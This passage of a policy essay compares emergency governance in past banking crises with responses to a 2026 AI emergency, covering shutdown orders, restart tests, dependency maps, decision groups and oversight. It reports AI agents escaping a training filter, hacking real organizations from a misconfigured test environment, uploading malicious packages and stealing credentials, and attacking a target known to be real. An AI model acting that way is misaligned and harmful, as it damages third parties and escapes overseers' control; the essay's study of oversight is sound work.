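A shutdown order could still be useful for the most capable models, if their developers keep the weights private. It would also delay an attacker who depends on a hosted model because he lacks the computing power to run a similar one. But it might cut off defenders who use the model to find and repair flaws. Officials would therefore need to find out whether attackers or defenders depend more on the system before switching it off.

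### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work without being ordered to. OpenAI halted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack in July. According to Axios, it then announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra*.

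Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and, for several weeks, paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It described both steps in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

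New York's bankers refused to close alone, and the usual fear about AI is that no developer will stop while its rivals continue. The August pauses are evidence against the strongest version of that fear. But they were short and mostly affected the training and testing of future models, so customers kept their existing products. Companies would find it much harder to withdraw those products for months.

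OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was also hard for outsiders to check, because it depended on the company's own confidence. Outsiders did not even have a consistent account of the incident that the new safeguards had to prevent. The government caused the June pause of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that pause also ended without a published test that the models had to pass. In 1933, depositors at least knew the three classes of banks and the reopening dates.

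### When to end a pause

An order to stop should have an end date. Roosevelt's first proclamation ran for four days, and he had to issue another to extend the bank holiday. H.R. 9917 sets no end date and no test for restarting, so an order would last until the secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. Congress could make an order lapse after, say, a week unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons. A lapse during an emergency would be dangerous, but renewing the order would take little work.

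The test for restarting should depend on the reason for stopping. If an agent escaped through a flaw in its test environment, the company should be able to identify the flaw, repair it and repeat the escape attempt to check that it now fails. If nobody knows why the agent tried to escape, the repair is weaker evidence that restarting is safe, because the agent may try something else.

Inspectors can learn only a limited amount from an agent's good behavior in tests. Suppose a repaired agent does 300 test tasks without misbehaving. An agent that misbehaved on average once in 100 tasks would pass this test about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the inspectors can be fairly sure that the true rate is below one in 100. But if the agent then does a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave thousands of times daily. To be equally sure that the rate was below one in a million, the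 inspectors would need about three million tasks without misbehavior, and the agent would have to behave in the tests as it does at work.

Restarting in stages limits the damage from a mistaken approval. Massachusetts let depositors withdraw money for food, fuel and medicine before anything else. A regulator could similarly restore a model first to hospitals that depend on it, with a person checking its work, and turn on its ability to run code or use the internet later. The milder steps in H.R. 9917 would allow this if the department took them in reverse, from suspension to restricted use to full use.

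Someone other than the company should judge the result. An auditor the company hires has a reason to be agreeable. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The California report suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure.

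If regulators clear companies at different times after a system-wide pause, customers will judge the companies by the order, as depositors judged banks in 1933. Each company would then lobby to be first, and regulators in a hurry could get the order wrong. Clearing all companies together would avoid the stigma of being cleared late, but sound systems would stay off until the slowest company was cleared. The evidence from 1933 favors clearing companies in stages, because reopening late hurt particular banks for years without measurably slowing the recovery around them.

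Emergency controls can also outlast their purpose by many years. The Treasury began licensing banks in 1933 so that they could reopen within days. The licensing remained formally in force until 1947, when Truman ended it by proclamation on the grounds that licensing normal banking business was no longer necessary.

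## Not knowing who is exposed to whom

In 1933, examiners could judge most banks from the banks' own books. By 2008, a large bank's safety also depended on whether other financial firms could pay what they owed it, and those firms depended on others. A firm's counterparties are the other parties to its contracts, and it would lose money if they failed. Under counterparty uncertainty, a firm knows its own contracts but cannot tell whether its counterparties' counterparties can pay.

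Ordinary risk is easier for lenders to manage because they can put a price on it. A bank that expects two in every hundred small businesses to default and repay nothing can add about two percentage points to the interest rate and keep lending. A bank that does not know how likely a loss is cannot do this calculation and may stop lending. Economists call this lack of known odds Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921.

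### A ring of ten banks

Caballero and Simsek (2013) showed in *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* that a small loss can make a whole banking system hoard cash. In their model, the banks form a ring, and each has lent to one neighbor and borrowed from the other. The numbers below fit this model and are easy to check by hand.

Ten banks each hold $4 billion in cash and $6 billion in loans they can sell. Each has also lent $30 billion to the bank before it in a ring and borrowed $30 billion from the bank after it, all due tomorrow. Then Bank 1 learns that it must pay $24 billion to an outsider, who has first claim on its money.

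If loans sell at full price, Bank 1 can raise $10 billion, and it also collects the $30 billion it lent. After paying the outsider, it has $16 billion left for Bank 2, $14 billion less than it owes. Bank 2 raises $10 billion towards that shortfall, so it pays Bank 3 $4 billion too little. Bank 3 covers the remaining gap from its own $10 billion and pays in full. Banks 4 to 10 lose nothing, and if they know the order of the ring, they know they are safe. Together they have $28 billion in cash, enough to buy the $18 billion of loans the first three banks are selling, so the price holds.

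Now suppose every bank knows that Bank 1 is in trouble, but each knows only which bank it lent to, not the order of the rest. Bank 2 knows it lent to Bank 1. The other eight know only that they did not, so any of them could be Bank 3. A bank that spent its cash on loans today and turned out to be Bank 3 could not pay its debts tomorrow, so all eight keep their cash and try to sell their loans too. With no banks buying, the price falls to what outsiders will pay, say 50 cents on the dollar.

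| | Every bank knows the order | Each bank knows only its own borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $1 of loans | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Cash each bank can raise | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Bank 1 underpays Bank 2 by | $14 billion | $17 billion |
| Bank 2 underpays Bank 3 by | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Bank 3 underpays Bank 4 by | 0 | $3 billion |
| Banks that fail | 2 | 3 |
| Banks that hoard cash | 3 | 10 |
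| Money left for new loans | $10 billion | 0 |

Only one more bank fails, but new lending stops completely. Banks 5 to 10 hoard cash although everyone pays them in full.

A slightly larger first loss can turn a contained failure into a general freeze. If Bank 1 loses $14 billion or less, Bank 2 can absorb whatever reaches it even at the low price, and the other banks know they are safe. If Bank 1 loses more than $20 billion, all ten banks hoard. Either outcome is possible in the range between, where the banks hoard only if they expect the price of loans to fall, much as depositors in Diamond's example run only if they expect a run.

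The banks in this model prepare for the worst case they cannot rule out. Only one of the eight can be Bank 3, so a less cautious bank might accept the one-in-eight chance. But a bank that would be ruined by guessing wrong has good reason to be cautious, and Caballero and Simsek say that ordinary dislike of risk is enough for their main results. Critics of older models of contagion object that it takes implausibly large losses to topple many banks in a row. This objection is weaker here, because two failures out of ten are enough to frighten the other banks.

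The panic would end at almost no cost if somebody could tell each bank its place in the ring. It would also end if the nine other banks each paid $1.5 billion toward Bank 1's loss, because Bank 2 could then absorb the rest and nobody would need to know the order. Each bank would come out ahead, since it loses $3 billion by selling its loans at half price. But no bank would volunteer, because it would benefit just as much if only the others paid. Caballero and Simsek therefore argue that a government could make every bank better off by taxing them all to pay for a rescue.

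### What officials did not know about AIG

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared the search for a firm's ultimate exposure to "a high-dimension Sudoku puzzle". Officials had almost no time to trace AIG's exposures. According to GAO's *Status of Government Assistance Provided to AIG*, the company had $830 billion in assets and more than 200 subsidiaries in over 130 countries. It had sold banks credit default swaps that insured them against losses on mortgage securities. When rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, those banks could demand collateral the company did not have.

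The Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion on September 16. It had never supervised the company, whose estimate of the cash it needed had grown by tens of billions of dollars over the previous weekend. Officials feared that a disorderly failure would spread, but had no time to establish which banks would lose money, how much they would lose, or which of them could bear the losses.

They had also misjudged what AIG needed. The loan's terms, including a high interest rate, came from a proposal drafted by private bankers. ITIJ's *AIG bailout criticised* reports that an audit by the special inspector general for the government's bailout fund concluded that these terms did not adequately address AIG's longer-term need for cash. According to the House Oversight Committee (2012), AIG soon drew about $61 billion of the loan, and the New York Fed believed another downgrade would probably have bankrupted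 the company. The government restructured the bailout in November.

That month the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy many of the securities AIG had insured. The banks received full value, partly from this company and partly from collateral AIG had already handed over. The public learned their names only in March 2009, when AIG published a list. Société Générale, a French bank, received the most at $16.5 billion, followed by Goldman Sachs at $14 billion and Merrill Lynch at $6.2 billion, according to Mind Over Market's *Audit* (2009), which reproduces the inspector general's figures.

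Even this list did not show who would have failed without the rescue. Goldman said it had bought protection against AIG's collapse, but it is unclear whether the firms that sold the protection could have paid.

SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (2009) criticized the New York Fed for making little effort to negotiate discounts. The inspector general wrote that the Fed's help "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars" to the counterparties (quoted in Calculated Risk, *TARP Watchdog*, 2009). The Fed disputed the criticism. It had lent to prevent a bankruptcy, so it could hardly threaten one to get a better price. Paying everyone in full also spared officials from finding out who could bear a loss, but some of the money probably went to banks that could have managed without it.

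### The stress tests of 2009

By early 2009 investors did not know what certain assets were worth, which banks held them, or how the government would treat banks with too little capital, as Donald Morgan of the New York Fed recalled in a 2011 post on Liberty Street Economics. In February the Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American bank holding companies. Supervisors would estimate whether each company had enough capital to keep lending through a recession worse than forecasters expected. They would use the same assumptions for all 19 so that investors could compare the results.

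The Fed published the results bank by bank on May 7. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. They had six months to raise it, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not get from private investors.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied banks' abnormal returns around the announcements. An abnormal return is the part of a share's rise or fall that the movement of the whole market does not explain. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short before the Fed told them, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected had worse returns. This finding depends on how well the study estimated investors' expectations, which nobody recorded directly.

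Heitz and Wheeler, in their work on American banks, note that studies of other stress tests disagree about how much investors learned. One reason may be that good news for some banks and bad news for others cancel out in an average. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) used a method that avoids this problem and found that later Fed tests gave investors information about both individual banks and the industry.

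None of this proves that the information ended the panic, because the Treasury promised capital at the same time. Without that promise, naming ten banks that were short of capital could have started runs on them. With it, investors could read a bad result as a shortfall that somebody would cover. The promise also answered Morgan's last question, about how the government would treat weak banks.

Europe's bank stress tests of July 2010 had no comparable common fund behind them, which gave supervisors a reason not to find shortfalls they could not fill. Officials examined 91 banks and found that only seven fell short, by €3.5 billion in total. Both Irish banks tested passed, but Ireland needed a rescue package four months later.

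The American tests mattered for counterparty uncertainty even though they did not reveal who had lent to whom. A bank that can absorb a loss does not pass it on, so investors who believe every large bank can absorb its losses have less need to know the order of the ring.

### What a map of AI dependencies would record

An AI emergency would raise similar questions about who depends on whom. A hospital knows which company supplies its scheduling software, but it may not know which AI model that software uses, or that a cloud company can replace the model without telling anyone. Officials considering an emergency shutdown would need a record of which services run on which model. Without one, they would learn which services depended on a model only when those services stopped.

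They would also need to know who holds a model's weights. Besides the developer, holders may include cloud companies that host the model and outside organizations that test it. After a theft, investigators could use a list of these holders to decide where to look first, though the list would be of little use for an open-weight model.

The hardest record to keep would list each agent's passwords and access keys, the networks it can connect to, and the person who can revoke its access. Agents get new permissions all the time, so a list that officials collected once a year would be out of date within days. Companies would have to generate the record automatically from the systems that grant access.

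After the 2008 crisis, the United States began requiring firms to report derivatives trades to central databases. Regulators also introduced a 20-character code for each company because they had struggled to add up exposures to firms that appeared under many names. A map of who depends on which AI models would need a similar code for every version of a model. Otherwise a hospital and a bank might both depend on the same faulty version without officials noticing.

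### Four developers and one testing firm

In 2026 four AI developers were exposed to the same faulty test environment, and none of them knew it. The environment belonged to Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack. In its tests, a model attacks simulated companies to find a hidden piece of information. The developers or Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and some of the models broke into real organizations.

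The companies' own statements give these dates:

| Developer | How it found out | When the affected organizations found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It began a review on July 23, found three incidents by July 24 and told Irregular on July 27 | July 27, for the two it could reach | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |
| Meta | It has not given a date | It has not given a date | August 5 |
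| Google | Irregular told it at the end of July | Google says it made sure they knew, but gives no date | September 18, after a *Wall Street Journal* report |

Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organizations Anthropic first reached had not noticed the break-ins.

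Some press reports confuse these events. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI (2026) states that the two are separate. The agents in that attack had to break out of OpenAI's test environment, while in Irregular's tests the connection was already open.

Irregular says it told the relevant developers about the problem in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's and Google's accounts agree, but Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

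Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later that month. It said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. It traced the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular still gave no total count.

Each developer, like a bank in the ring, knew about its own contract with Irregular but not which rivals had used the same environment. OpenAI received a private warning two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, but for seven weeks, outsiders trying to judge how widespread the problem was had an incomplete list of the developers involved.

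Irregular had the full client list but had reasons to keep it private, because its customers were deciding what to disclose. Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because its model had done no damage. That standard is understandable for one company, but other users of the same environment needed the warning whether or not Google's tests had hurt anyone. If Irregular had been required to give the list to a regulator on July 27, officials could have called every developer on it that day.

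### Exposures that no contract lists

AIG's contracts were on file, and with enough time somebody could have added them up. An AI agent can create a connection that did not exist when the test began. In one incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The security company would not have appeared on any list of Anthropic's or Irregular's partners, and the model's task did not mention it.

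Agents can also connect two developers that have no contract with each other. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model found and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

Models in the same environment also behaved differently. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in all four runs of one test and attacked it anyway. A map that recorded only which models had used Irregular's environment would not have shown this difference.

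Even the records of what agents have done are hard to search. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test runs, but its search missed some that had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and, according to its later assessment, found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had not anticipated the behavior in its pre-release tests. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had warned that similar misbehavior might remain undetected.

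The contrast with finance is only partial. SVB's supervisors could learn from its deposit contracts the most that each customer could withdraw, but not how fast customers would leave. An agent's access can set a similar limit. Officials may not be able to predict what an agent will do, but they can ask what it could reach if it did the worst its access allowed.

That answer would have been wrong in Irregular's tests, because Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed the machines were offline. Someone needed to try opening an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped. Supervisors in 2009 did not simply accept the banks' own loss estimates, and inspectors would likewise need to test a sample of the entries in an AI map.

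Publishing such a map would be more dangerous than publishing the stress test results. The Treasury could fill a bank's capital gap with money, but nobody can instantly repair every hospital system that depends on a faulty model, and attackers could use the map to find the unrepaired ones. Officials would do better to keep the details confidential, warn the affected organizations first and publish once the repairs are done. They should still set a deadline for publication.

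## Small decision groups and their accountability

In a financial panic, a few people usually hold the sensitive information and decide what to do. A small decision group is a handful of officials who make the main choices in an emergency, or settle them in practice before a larger body votes.

Arguments about small decision groups often conflate having few people decide, keeping their discussions secret while they decide, and leaving the decision unreviewed afterwards. Each can exist without the others. A criminal jury deliberates in private, but it gives its verdict in open court and the defendant can appeal. The Fed's interest-rate committee also meets in private but later publishes its transcripts. The need for speed is a good reason to let few people decide, and sometimes to keep their discussions secret for a few days, but it doesn't justify preventing a review, which can wait until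 the urgency has passed.

### The core group of 2008

Paulson told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he, Bernanke and Geithner had about a year to get to know one another before the crisis. Geithner said they trusted each other enough to disagree and keep proposing alternatives. Their backgrounds differed. Paulson had run the investment bank Goldman Sachs, Bernanke had studied the Great Depression, and Geithner had worked on earlier crises at the Treasury. They could change a plan over the phone, without briefing a large committee first.

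Secrecy protected the firms under discussion, because lenders would have fled any bank if they had learned that officials were considering its possible failure. Public agreement among officials also helped, since a promise is less convincing if another official seems to doubt it.

Paulson admitted that the group had "erred on the side of stability" in its public statements. It did not explain how dire things were or how little authority it had, because it feared frightening the markets. Paulson thought a franker account might have made the rescues look less unfair. Geithner was less sure that more openness would have helped, because for months the group did not know what it would have to do next.

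Congress learned of the AIG loan at a private meeting. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, thanked Bernanke and Paulson for explaining it, but told them that they did not have congressional approval. "This is your call and your responsibility," he said, as Bernanke recalled it. That made clear who was answerable, but legislators had no chance to refuse the loan.

### The clause that barred court review

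Days later the Treasury sent Congress its three-page request for $700 billion. Under Section 8 of the draft, Paulson's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". He would have had to report to Congress within three months of first using the power, and then twice a year.

The drafters worried that a lawsuit from one disappointed seller might freeze the purchases during the panic. But the clause also barred courts from reviewing the purchases years later, when a lawsuit could no longer have stopped them. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said the proposal put the Constitution at risk as well as the economy. Negotiators soon dropped the clause, but the Treasury had lost goodwill over it by the time the House voted down the first version of the bill.

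The law Congress passed in October let courts overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, but barred them from halting the main purchases unless the Treasury was violating the Constitution. This was a better answer to the drafters' worry, because the Treasury could act at once but would still have to defend its decisions later.

### Blind spots, interests and missing records

People who trust one another may also share assumptions. Paulson said the three men argued about many things but never about whether to risk the failure of a systemically important firm. Their agreement saved time and was probably right, but it left nobody in the group to argue the opposite case. Bernanke said they knew there was a housing bubble but did not understand how it could set off a panic in other kinds of credit.

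Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in a small group, because excluding one member removes much of the group's knowledge. Paulson had agreed to stay out of matters specific to Goldman Sachs, his former firm. He received a waiver on September 17, 2008, the day after the Fed agreed to the AIG loan, and Goldman later received billions as one of AIG's counterparties. Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board while he was a director and shareholder of Goldman, and resigned from the Fed post in May 2009. Neither Paulson's waiver nor Friedman's dual role proves that anyone favored Goldman, which would have gained from almost any rescue of AIG, but outsiders had to trust that no one had.

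The records of the Lehman weekend are poor. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball argued that the Fed could legally have lent to Lehman, and he found no evidence that officials had examined at the time whether it had enough collateral. He also concluded that Paulson had taken the lead, although the law gave the decision to the Fed. Bernanke and Geithner still maintain that Lehman was too weak to lend to. Figures written down that Sunday would have given both sides something to check, though they would not have ended the dispute.

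### Do groups decide more slowly?

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as the Fed's vice chairman believing that committees tend to be slow. He and fellow economist John Morgan tested this in *Are two heads better than one?* (2005) by having students play two games alone and in groups of five.

In one game a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 percent of one color, and the players had to say which color. They started with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer and lost one for every draw between the change and their answer. A correct answer seven draws late scored 93, and a wrong answer after the same delay scored 33.

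Groups waited 6.6 draws on average and individuals 6.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Groups also scored better. Whether they decided by majority or unanimously made almost no difference. The results were similar in the other game, in which the students set interest rates for a simulated economy.

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley. Unemployment began at 5 percent and inflation at 2 percent, and a hidden shock then pushed the economy off course. Players lost 10 points for each percentage point by which they missed either target. Groups again beat individuals without needing more data. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

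Some groups had a leader, the student who had scored highest alone. Leaders could break ties and earned double rewards. They had outscored their groupmates by nearly 11 points on average when playing alone, but groups with leaders did no better than groups without them.

The experiments are decent evidence for giving a decision to four or five people instead of one, and for not letting the cleverest member dominate. They are much weaker evidence about how long a meeting takes. Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data the players wanted before acting, and set no time limit. A group that needs no more data than one person might still take hours longer to decide.

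The students also saw the same numbers and shared a score. During a weekend rescue, one official may know the law and another the state of a firm's collateral, so a real group may do better. But it may also do worse, because officials have agencies and reputations to protect, while a wrong guess about the urn cost a student only 12 cents.

### Controls before, during and after a decision

Controls on a small group differ most in when they take effect.

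| When it takes effect | Example from 2008 | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Agreement of several agencies | Refuse a measure or change its terms | The agencies may simply defer to the core group |
| While the program runs | Congressional Oversight Panel and special inspector general | Question officials and publish criticism | Could not stop a payment |
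| Afterwards | Lawsuits | Examine evidence, declare an act unlawful, award money | Takes years, and few people have the right to sue |

A decision that needs several agencies' approval can still be quick. In March 2023 the boards of the FDIC and the Fed, and the Treasury secretary, all approved the systemic risk exception within a weekend. An agency outside the core group can also improve the terms. In October 2008, Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner wanted the FDIC to give a broad guarantee of bank debts, but Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chair, resisted. The FDIC ended up guaranteeing mainly new debt, in limited amounts and for a fee, whereas Ireland had guaranteed existing bonds as well a few weeks earlier. The FDIC collected about $10 billion and paid out very little. Bair had an insurance fund to protect and did not have to rely on the core group's analysis, because her own staff advised her.

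Elizabeth Warren, a law professor, chaired the five-member Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel could hold hearings and request documents but could not compel testimony. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank shares and related rights worth about $176 billion. The special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, could issue subpoenas and investigate crimes, but the Senate did not confirm him until December 8, 2008, after the Treasury had paid out well over $150 billion. Both bodies were better placed to improve later payments than to prevent early mistakes.

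The courts took much longer to review the AIG rescue. The government had taken an almost 80 percent stake in AIG in return for its loan. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011 for roughly $40 billion. Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner all testified at the trial in 2014.

In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Fed's emergency powers let it charge interest but not take ownership of the borrower. He awarded Starr no damages, however, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have been left with nothing. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his finding that the Fed had acted illegally. It held that any claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, almost ten years after the loan, so there was still no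 binding ruling on whether the Fed could take the shares.

The case put sworn testimony and internal emails on the public record, which may have been its main benefit. It was a weak deterrent, since an official who saves a firm by unlawful means may owe its owners nothing. A developer that the government wrongly shut down would have a stronger claim for damages, because it had a working business before the shutdown.

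### Who would sit in the room

American law does not settle who would decide in an AI emergency. The Commerce Department acted in June, while H.R. 9917 would give the decision to the Homeland Security secretary. Any group would need the official who can sign the order, a lawyer, someone who represents the hospitals or utilities at risk, and an engineer who can read an agent's records. The company would have to explain its evidence, but it should not have a vote.

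Few people outside the company could check that evidence in time. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency is the government's main judge of new models and assesses them with a secret benchmark. A benchmark measures what a model can do before release, so it would not show what a particular agent had done in the past six hours. METR and Redwood Research saw OpenAI's records only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

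An outside evaluator who already had access to a developer's records could read them the same night. The government would have to arrange that access and the security clearances beforehand. Otherwise the group would have to accept the company's account or order a stop with little evidence.

Most people who can read such records work for the developer, a rival or a contractor that the industry pays. A rival's engineer may exaggerate the danger, and the developer's own engineer may play it down. Choosing experts from different employers and writing down their disagreements would reduce this bias but not remove it. The group should record who was present, what evidence they saw and why they acted. That would take perhaps 15 minutes, and an inspector general could read the record the next day.

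### Four limits on governors

State governors might also have to decide, often under emergency laws that legislators wrote for floods and fires. Those laws can let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property after any "man-made" disaster. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed reforms that amount to four limits on using such powers for AI:

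- a trigger that rests on objective findings, perhaps by a technical body independent of the company involved;
- approval by the legislature within a short time, such as 14 days, or the declaration lapses;
- a fixed duration, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal;
- a list of the powers available for AI incidents, excluding the most sweeping ones.

The proposal draws on states' experience in the pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato thinks these changes were needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

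Making the declaration lapse is the strongest idea of the four. Under federal law, by contrast, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has been in force for more than 45 years. A lapse rule works only if the legislature can meet in time, and some state legislatures are out of session for much of the year.

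The trigger for emergency action is the weakest part. Cato says a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, but also that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours. These positions are hard to reconcile because a company's warning may be the only evidence available that early. A legislature could let a governor act on such a warning for, say, 72 hours and require an independent finding after that.

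Denying a governor the power to commandeer property would prevent abuse, but it could also stop the governor from taking over computing capacity that hospitals needed during an attack. Legislators could allow that one use and require payment for it.

The Cato Institute also objected when Senator Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor on December 2, warning that such language could make people slower to believe a real alarm. His speech invoked no legal power, so it did far less than an emergency declaration would.

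### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Eastern Eye, *Trump’s AI power move*).

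The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It is also expected to look for ways to improve incident response "using existing authorities", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027. The White House account of the meeting, as described in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

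The Force can coordinate agencies, but its announced mandate does not let it order a company to stop a model. Clayton said that any wrongdoing would be a matter for the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both agencies mostly investigate after the event. The Justice Department has its own task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). None of the Force's four leaders heads Homeland Security or the Commerce Department, which issued the June letter.

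The Super Intelligence Force might still end up making the decisions, as Paulson seems to have done over Lehman without the legal authority. Its leaders have a direct line to the president and have already warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not say how late a notice must be to count as delayed. Congress did not create the Force and so has not given it a special inspector general or an oversight panel. An intelligence chief can also classify much of what the Force sees, which would make a later review harder.

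David Sacks, who was chosen to lead the risk study, is a technology investor and publicly took the government's side against Anthropic over Fable. He may have been right about Fable, but someone who took no part in that dispute should review his findings on how companies control their models.

On December 3 the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Audits may find weaknesses before an emergency, but they are too slow to guide a decision during one. The early-warning system for breaches and hacks that Michael is developing could help more if its warnings quickly reach an official with the legal power to act.

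## Private firms that carry out the response

Officials with clear legal power to act may lack the staff to use it. In 2008 the Fed could lend against mortgage securities, but it had few staff who could value them. It turned to delegated execution, in which officials decide what should happen and a private firm does the work. The firm may buy a failing company, manage assets the government has taken on, distribute public money, or supply expertise that officials lack.

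### JPMorgan and Bear Stearns

On Thursday, March 13, 2008, Bear Stearns told officials that it might not be able to pay its debts the next day. On Friday the Fed lent $13 billion to a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase, which passed the money on to Bear Stearns. On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm for $2 a share, down from Friday's close of $30, and promised to guarantee its trades. JPMorgan did not want about $30 billion of Bear's mortgage assets, so the Fed lent $29 billion to Maiden Lane, a new company created to hold them. JPMorgan agreed to take roughly the first $1 billion of losses.

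The Fed had no authority to buy an investment bank and no staff to run one. JPMorgan had the money and the traders, and it could reassure Bear Stearns's creditors before markets opened on Monday by guaranteeing Bear's obligations. But its lawyers wrote the guarantee in a hurry, and it bound JPMorgan even if Bear's shareholders rejected the sale. That gave the shareholders more bargaining power, and a week later JPMorgan raised its price to $10 a share.

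Maiden Lane repaid the Fed in 2012, but JPMorgan came to regret buying Bear Stearns. In 2013 it agreed to pay $13 billion to settle government claims over mortgage securities, many of which Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had sold before JPMorgan bought those firms. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, told shareholders in 2015 that the bank would not do something like Bear Stearns again. JPMorgan deserves limited sympathy, because it bought Bear Stearns cheaply and knew that lawsuits might follow. But officials still have a problem if its experience deters the next suitable buyer.

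### BlackRock and the Fed's bonds

The New York Fed then chose BlackRock, a large investment manager, to manage Maiden Lane's assets, and later those of two similar companies that the Fed set up for AIG. It paid BlackRock $181.8 million for valuing assets, selling securities and negotiating with counterparties, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011). BlackRock got the AIG work without competition because it had already valued the same assets for AIG. That saved time, but it meant that AIG's former adviser was now working for AIG's lender.

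In March 2020 the New York Fed hired BlackRock again, a day after announcing that it would buy corporate bonds. More than half of the money the Fed then spent went into exchange-traded funds, and BlackRock was the largest manager of such funds. BlackRock agreed to give back the fees it earned on the Fed's holdings of BlackRock funds. That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, although the Fed's purchases may still have made those funds more attractive to other investors.

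### Banks and the Paycheck Protection Program

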